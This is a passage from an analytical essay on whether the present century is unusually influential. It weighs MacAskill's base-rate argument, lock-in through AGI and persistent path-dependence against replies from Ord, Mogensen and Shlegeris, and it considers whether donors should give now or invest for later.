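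That would be more useful for judging proxies than another list of lasting effects. Researchers tend to study events they already suspect of having such effects, and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a finding that no effect remains. So even if all 30 results were right, they wouldn't show whether large events have lasting effects more often than small ones.

### The size of the push and how long it lasts

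The total difference that an event makes depends on its size and its duration. If an effect fades at a steady rate, the total is

total effect = 1.44 × initial size × half-life

where the half-life is the time in which the effect falls by half. An effect that starts at 100 units and halves every 10 years adds up to about 1,440 unit-years. An effect that starts at 1 unit and halves every 2,000 years adds up to about 2,880, twice as much, although it was only a hundredth of the size at the start.

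Every proxy in the earlier sections measures something about an effect's initial size, and none measures its half-life. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 released an enormous amount of energy, but by 1960 the city had more people than before the war. The bomb still affects how governments think about war.

A proxy could still be related to how long effects last. Richer societies can afford archives and printed books, which help ideas survive, and governments that can carry out their decisions may be better at protecting what they create. But fast change can make an old plan useless within decades. The test could help show which of these matters more, but only if researchers measure duration separately.

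### The wash-out objection

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that anything they do, short of preventing human extinction, will have much effect on it, because they expect later events to erase whatever they achieve. That is likely over long periods if the yearly risk never falls. A reform with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being erased each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

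Extinction seems different because nobody can undo it. The first settlers of New Zealand, who probably numbered no more than a few thousand, hunted the giant flightless moa to extinction within about 200 years.

MacAskill replies that human extinction is less of a special case than it looks. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if no other species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50 percent. If both chances are a half, our part of space stays empty in only a quarter of cases where humans die out. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here. Its value depends on whether a human civilization would be better than its replacements, and the objection claims that nobody can make that kind of prediction.

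This is a good reply to anyone who makes an exception for extinction. It doesn't help against someone who doubts all long-range predictions, so MacAskill also has to show that other effects could last. He sets three conditions:

- The effect could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's whole life, assuming that is a long time.
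- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

He calls an effect that meets all three "persistent path-dependence", a term he prefers to "lock-in". A ruler who could change the laws but never wants to may shape the future as much as one who has made them impossible to change.

The Peruvian case may meet the first condition but falls far short of the second. Christianity has lasted much longer, but it is hard to believe that anyone in the first century could have predicted whether its effects in a million years would be good.

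### Why MacAskill expects some effects to last

Civilization has changed constantly for most of its history, which seems to support the objection. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning but always ends up in one slot. He thinks two of the main causes of change could end.

One limit on lasting influence is that people die and can't choose their successors' values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, might remove that limit. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. If anyone suspected that the working version had drifted from its purpose, they could compare it with the original. Rulers might also live indefinitely, design the preferences of the next generation, or alter their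 own minds so their views could never change.

The other cause is disruption from outside. New inventions would stop upsetting governments once people had discovered nearly everything, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even if there were several powers, defence might be so much easier than attack that none could conquer another. MacAskill thinks this could be true between star systems, in which case whoever settled them first might keep them.

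A group wouldn't need all of this at once. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, the group has a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, which would keep it in power for 10,230 years. If it instead faced a 10 percent risk of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero.

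Even a group with a 90 percent chance of keeping power at each stage will eventually lose it if the stages never end. But if the risk halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. The argument therefore depends on whether people in power can keep reducing the danger faster than new dangers appear.

MacAskill lists historical purges to support the claim that people would try to entrench themselves. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect was gone. But Mary I's campaign against English Protestants collapsed when she died, and the regimes of Hitler and Pol Pot both fell within about a dozen years. The list is good evidence that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but much more mixed evidence about how long they succeed.

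He replies that none of these rulers had the technology he describes. That is true, but the technology could also help a ruler's opponents. An AGI that enforced a constitution perfectly would also enforce the constitution's mistakes, which might give the people in power a reason to switch it off.

He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The American founders' values might even last, if the United States led in developing AGI and then built liberal ideas into institutions that AGI enforced. In that case, what people did centuries after them would determine how long the founders' influence lasted.

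### How far the historical record reaches

Suppose civilization lasts a million years and a tenth of that counts as a meaningful fraction. An effect would then have to last 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as people have kept written records. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of ending each year could be no more than about 1 in 140,000.

We can't tell from the record whether the risk is that small or much larger. An institution with a yearly risk of 1.2 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of surviving for 240 years, as the American constitution has. For a religion that has lasted 2,000 years, the yearly risk that gives the same chance is about 0.15 percent, and at that rate it would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting another 10,000. The evidence is weaker still because both examples are famous survivors, and many other institutions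 and religions disappeared.

The test can therefore show which past effects lasted for centuries, but not whether any effect will last for 100,000 years. It can't refute MacAskill either, because he argues that new technology will change how long effects last. Judging that claim requires examining the technology.

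## Comparing the present with other periods

The table compares several proxies for 1500, 1870 and 2010 to help rank the present against the past. Population and output per person come from DeLong's 2022 lecture, and the growth rates come from DeLong's later account of his index. The other rows follow from the first two.

| Measure | 1500 | 1870 | 2010 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
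| Population | 500 million | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | How many people could act? |
| Output per person | $900 | $1,300 | $11,600 | How much could an average person do? |
| World output | $0.45 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $80 trillion | How much could everyone do together? |
| DeLong's index (1870 = 1) | 0.43 | 1 | 21 | How much useful knowledge did people have? |
| Yearly growth of the index in the era up to that date | 0.06% | 0.33% | 2.1% | How fast was that knowledge growing? |
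| $1 million as a fraction of world output | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 80 million | How much did a fixed sum weigh against everyone else's money? |
| Average yearly incomes that $1 million would pay | 1,111 | 769 | 86 | Roughly how many people could it hire? |

(DeLong's published index values are slightly different: 0.46 for 1500 and 27.1 for 2024. The growth rates cover 800 to 1500, 1770 to 1870, and the years since 1870.)

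The year 2010 ranks first in five rows and last in the other two. Humanity as a whole could do far more in 2010 than in 1500, but $1 million was 178 times as large a share of world output in 1500.

The figures in the growth row also depend on whether growth is measured before or after a given date. DeLong's index grew by 0.33 percent a year in the century before 1870 and by at least 2.1 percent a year afterwards. Measuring forward from 1870 therefore gives the same figure as measuring back from 2010.

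The estimates are less reliable for earlier dates. Official statistics support the figures for 2010, and censuses support the population figure for 1870. DeLong calls the population figure for 1500 a well-informed guess. His 1998 series, which he later reprinted at Equitable Growth, puts it at 425 million, and using that number would make world output in 1500 about 15 percent lower. These uncertainties don't change the order of the three dates. Comparisons with dates before 1500 are riskier, since one estimate for 5000 BC is about eight times as high as the others.

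The comparison also depends on the unit. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50 percent in twenty years without using more energy. A fixed sum of money therefore became a third smaller as a share of output, while a megajoule remained the same share of energy use. Comparing wealth by prices is also difficult because people's tastes differ. Someone who cared only about dodo meat would consider some people in the past far richer than anyone today.

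If a given fraction of world output did equal good at all three dates, a donor with $1 million could have done 178 times as much good in 1500 as in 2010. For the present to be more influential than 1500, in MacAskill's sense of the good that a unit of resources can do, the same fraction would have to do more than 178 times as much good now as it did then.

### What people in 1600 did not know

MacAskill thinks differences in knowledge matter when comparing periods. In his view, a well-educated European in 1600 should clearly have passed resources on to us rather than tried to do good directly. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that mice formed by themselves in piles of straw, and that a murdered body would bleed if the murderer came near. Nobody then knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano might threaten humanity, and nobody could have done anything about it.

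Moral beliefs matter even more in his argument. People in 1600 generally accepted slavery, celebrated torture, and gave women and people of other religions a lower moral standing than Christian men. A generous person might have paid for the persecution of heretics, and a harmful donation would not have been better for being a large fraction of world output.

MacAskill builds an inductive argument from this comparison. People have become more influential over time, mainly because they have learned more, and they will probably keep learning. So the people we could pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

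He finds the same trend over shorter periods, though less clearly. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. The trend also appears if donors care only about their own contemporaries. In the 1920s nobody had cheap lifesaving medicines to give to the world's poorest people. By the 1970s such medicines existed, and eradicating smallpox did enormous good for its cost, although donors could not have reliably identified it beforehand.

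Greater knowledge in the future can be a reason to pass money on instead of spending it now. Suppose you have a 60 percent chance of spending a sum well, which would produce 1 unit of good, and otherwise it would produce none. A later person who knows more would have an 80 percent chance. Passing the money on raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8, so it would be worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to do it.

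The same reasoning applies when a later person might have better options. If your best option is worth 1 unit, and a later person has an even chance of an option worth 2 units or one worth half a unit, passing the money on is worth 1.25 units. If the chance of the better option is only 10 percent, passing it on is worth 0.65 units, and spending it yourself is better.

These examples assume that you and the later person agree about what is good. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill admits that this assumption is contentious. A Victorian who thought values were just a matter of what each person cared about might have preferred a clumsy attempt to promote Victorian values to a skilful attempt by us to promote ours. MacAskill is more sympathetic to the view that people can make moral progress, in which case later people are likely to have better aims as well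 as better methods.

I find the comparison with 1600 convincing for most kinds of direct spending, but it doesn't show how much more influential we are. By the table's figures, a donor in 1500 who did a hundredth as much good as we do with the same fraction of world output would still have done more good per dollar. MacAskill's conclusion holds only if early donors were almost completely unable to help the distant future, or were likely to harm it.

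### Whether a rising trend favours saving

Mogensen thinks the inductive argument fails largely because the line between spending and investing is unclear. He also objects that most of MacAskill's evidence compares the present with one earlier date at a time. It shows that we are more influential than people in 1600 or 1920, but is little help in judging whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, so it is weak evidence of a long trend. He adds that this evidence implies we are the most influential people so far, which is the sort of claim MacAskill elsewhere says we should distrust.

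Mogensen also points out that a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same date. MacAskill looks at how much good direct spending could do in different periods. But the good that people could do by investing may have risen as well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the good from each unit of resources was as follows:

| Year | Spent directly | Invested |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 1 |
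| 1800 | 10 | 10 |
| 2000 | 100 | 100 |

Direct spending has become a hundred times as effective, but direct spending and investing were equally good at every date, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer investing now.

Mogensen is right that a rising trend in direct spending can't settle the question. But the two columns in his example can match only if people lost or misused at least nine-tenths of what they saved, because a unit saved in 1600 that reached 1800 intact would have done 10 units of good, not 1. That may well have happened with many bequests. If savings are safer now, the trend gives more support to investing than his example suggests.

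This rise in influence can't continue forever. MacAskill accepts that learning will slow down and that each later generation has a little less future left to influence. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that part of the recent rise comes from a growing risk of extinction. If humanity is to last for a very long time, that risk must eventually fall almost to zero, so this kind of influence can't keep rising. He thinks some later year may well be more important than this one but could still fall within this century.

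### Living on one planet

Later people have the advantage of knowing more, but we may have an advantage because our civilization is small. MacAskill suggests three reasons why people who all live on one planet could be unusually influential. A single disaster could kill everyone. Any given sum of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in a civilization spread over many stars. And we can communicate with almost anyone immediately, whereas a message takes about four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

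He calls this an important argument but limits it in two ways. Spreading out protects people against some dangers much more than others. The chance of a major asteroid collision is only about 1 in 100 million a year, and astronomers have found over 95 percent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. By contrast, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that would permanently destroy humanity's potential) at about one in six this century, with almost two-thirds of that risk coming from AI that doesn't share human aims. A hostile AI able to kill everyone on one planet could probably reach a second.

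MacAskill also thinks people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even if they settle the solar system, one group could still influence everyone else fairly easily, because light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. The argument therefore applies to a very long period, of which this century is a small part.

Only the point about shares of world output favours the present over the next few centuries. If the world economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, a fixed sum's share of output halves about every 20 years, whether or not anyone leaves Earth. But a donor whose investments return more than 3.5 percent a year avoids that loss.

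### The base-rate argument

The claim that ours is the most influential time of all compares the present with every other period, including future ones. MacAskill argues that we should start out thinking it extremely unlikely, because with no other information, you should reason as if you were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. For example, about 5.4 million people live in Scotland, so if you know only that you are one of them, your chance of being among the 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

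If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. MacAskill considers that figure cautious. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and settling just 0.1 percent of the galaxy's stars could bring the number of future people to a trillion trillion, which would make the chance one in a million trillion.

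Evidence could raise these starting probabilities, or priors. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments that this century is special are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened yet, so MacAskill doubts that they give a factor anywhere near 10 million.

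We accept some claims with tiny priors. If you shuffle a pack of cards and look through it, the order you see had a prior of about 1 in 10^68, and you should still believe what you see. But if the cards are in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill compares the claim that we are among the most influential people ever to the perfectly ordered pack, because it has an obvious alternative explanation, that we have reasoned badly. People notice what is happening around them more easily than they imagine what will happen in a thousand years.

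His example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin united China in 221 BC, but its dynasty fell about 15 years later. Emperors continued to rule in China until 1912, though, so Li Si exaggerated but was not entirely wrong.

Historical proxies can barely shift a prior like this. Suppose perfect data showed that all of the roughly 100 billion people who lived before us were less influential than we are. With a hundred trillion people still to come, that would rule out only about one in a thousand of the people who might be more influential than us.

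The growth rate distinguishes the present from other periods somewhat better, because growth as fast as today's can't last. MacAskill reasons that if you think there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within a 10,000-year period that includes the present. But if you spread that 10 percent evenly over the hundred centuries, this century gets only 0.1 percent.

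### A prior counted in lives

Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its prior, and that this prior is wrong. Some events that could make a century decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. An early one prevents all later ones, so earlier centuries should have a higher prior.

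Suppose nobody knows how likely such an event is in any one century. A rule from the mathematician Laplace says that if it has not happened in *n* centuries, the chance that it happens in the next is

1 / (*n* + 2)

Our species is about 2,000 centuries old, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a version that treats very high and very low risks as more likely than middling ones. It gives 1 / (2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002.

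He then argues for measuring history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts for about a twentieth of human history so far. That raises the chance to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with the version he prefers. A Bayes factor between 2 and 4 would then be enough to raise the chance to 10 percent.

MacAskill made several objections:

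- Ord's rule concerns whether a decisive event will happen, which is a different matter from whether we are the people who can do most about it. A lock-in might be likely but impossible for us to influence.
- If the first person who ever lived had applied the rule to strength, they would have given themselves a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors.
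- The answer depends on when you start counting. Starting with the first mammals gives a very different figure from starting with the Industrial Revolution.
- The chances don't add up to one. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them a total chance of only three-quarters of including the most influential person, although one of them must be.
- The rule gives the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values as to a lock-in of any values at all, though the first is only one case of the second.

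Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for qualities such as strength if the total population is known, but would if nobody has any idea how many people there will be. In that case, the first person is much more likely to be the strongest ever than the thousandth, who may never exist. He would also use it for events that rule out later ones. He accepted that more specific events need lower priors. But he objected that MacAskill's prior would put the chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century at almost zero before anyone had looked at the evidence.

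Shlegeris illustrated this problem with the original version of MacAskill's 2019 post, which assumed a 0.01 percent chance that civilization would last a trillion years. If every century were equally dangerous, that assumption would require an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century. MacAskill has since reworded that part, so the objection no longer applies to the post.

I think MacAskill's objections show that Ord's 5 percent is not a probability that we are among the most influential people ever. But they don't refute Ord's weaker claim that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving early people more weight, though in the later chapter he treats their advantages as evidence rather than as part of the prior. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns and estimated a chance of more than 50 percent that the most important moment was in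 the past, and 2 percent that it would come in the next ten centuries.

Ord's figure of 5 percent is 5 million times MacAskill's figure of one in a hundred million, while no measure in the table of three dates changes by more than a factor of 178. Someone who gave Ord's figure a tenth of the weight and MacAskill's the rest would still start at about 0.5 percent.

### Extinction and being early

Mogensen objects that the base-rate argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that a vast number of people will follow us. If we knew this assumption was true, we would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Parfit, however, thought our time was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it.

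Mogensen therefore considers a future that is vast only on average, with some chance of early extinction. You can't find the prior by dividing by the average number of people. You have to work out the chance in each possible future and then average those chances. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, that possibility alone gives

0.1 × (1 million / 7.7 billion) = about 1 in 77,000

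This is more than 10 trillion times as high as MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

The correction is sound, but strong evidence is still needed. Getting from 1 in 77,000 to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Most of the correction's increase in the prior also comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. MacAskill can reply that Parfit seems to have believed as well that if humanity survives, we will have been among the most influential of trillions of people. The prior for that claim is as low as it was before the correction.

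Shlegeris's main reply deals with those long futures. He agrees that there is something suspicious about finding ourselves at the hinge of history, but thinks most of the suspicion comes from how early we are. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is only about 1 in 1,000. If about a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being so early.

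He also finds it plausible that early times matter more, because a small population on one planet could easily die out, while no single threat could destroy a civilization spread across distant galaxies. So if our situation looks too unlikely to be real, he thinks we should doubt that we are early. Humanity may have no vast future, or we may be living in a simulation of the past. The 2019 post also raises the simulation idea, on the grounds that our descendants would be especially interested in the most influential period, but MacAskill is reluctant to put much weight on it.

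Shlegeris's argument works better for centuries than for individuals. Even if the million most influential people were all among the first 100 billion, a random person from those 100 billion would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. But very few people try to influence the distant future, and someone who does is not a random member of the group.

### MacAskill's later view

In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that we live at the most influential time at 0.1 to 1 percent, though he called the range very made-up and unstable. He has since become much more willing to believe that the present is special. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by very rapid technological change.

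He gave two reasons. First, he had been informally comparing forecasts based on broad historical patterns with forecasts based on how a particular process works, and thought those based on a process had done better. In early 2020, for example, people who followed the exponential growth of coronavirus cases could see that ordinary life was about to change. He also mentioned solar power and AI. Second, evidence about AI had become much better, with measured trends in computing power and tests of how well models do machine learning research.

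He also argued that investment in AI is growing so fast that AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one over the next five to ten years, and that this can happen only once. An industry's share of the economy can grow a hundredfold from 0.5 percent, but it can at most double from 50 percent.

This is a substantial change of mind, but it doesn't directly answer the base-rate argument. The comparison of forecasts was informal, which he regretted, and successful forecasts are easier to remember than failed ones. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, don't share many of his views. Explosive growth in AI would show that a decade was unusual, but not that the people living in it could steer what happened. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the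 future could be. This is closer to a claim about influence, but it still concerns how much gets settled, not how much a donor could change.

### Spending now or investing for later

The debate matters in practice because donors have to decide when to use their money. Mogensen points out that only present and future people matter to this decision, since donors can't send money into the past. Donors therefore don't need to know whether this is the most influential time ever. A donor who can't pass resources on for more than 1,000 years needs to compare the present only with the next ten centuries. Before looking at any evidence, that donor would give this century about a one in ten chance of being the most influential in that period.

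MacAskill replies that a fund might last longer than that, and that even a small chance of this could matter if the fund grew large enough. He also distinguishes the claim that people in this millennium are more influential than those in later ones from the claim that we are more influential than people in the next few centuries, and finds the second harder to argue for.

MacAskill's fund earns 5 percent a year and grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the good done were proportional to the amount spent, spending now would be better only if the same sum did over 17,000 times as much good now as it would then. But additional spending usually does less good. If four times as much money does only twice as much good, the fund would do about 130 times as much good after 200 years of growth. And if there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody steals, taxes away or misuses the whole fund, it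 has only a 13 percent chance of surviving for 200 years. With both adjustments, spending now is better if the same sum does more than about 18 times as much good now as it would after the wait.

Aggregate capacity measures none of the inputs to that calculation, such as how quickly extra money loses its effect, how safe a fund would be, or which good projects other people have already paid for. The total could be the same whether a thousand donors were already funding vaccine research or none were. Opportunities also differ between people alive at the same time. MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic may be unable to use any of the opportunities that make the present influential.

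A rise in aggregate capacity can favour either investing money to give later or giving it now. Richer and better-informed successors could use a donor's money better, which favours investing. But they would also have far more money of their own, so they might need the donor's less, which favours giving now.

The base-rate argument doesn't clearly favour investing either. Shlegeris notes that if money can grow reliably for a very long time, early donors have far better opportunities than almost anyone later, because they can start the fund. Anyone who thinks it too unlikely that we are exceptionally influential should be equally suspicious of the claim that we have such exceptional opportunities to invest.

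A donor can also divide the money. The 2019 post suggests that even a 0.1 percent chance that this is the most influential time could justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best in that case, because so much would be at stake. The rest could go into a long-term fund or into research that helps later donors choose better.
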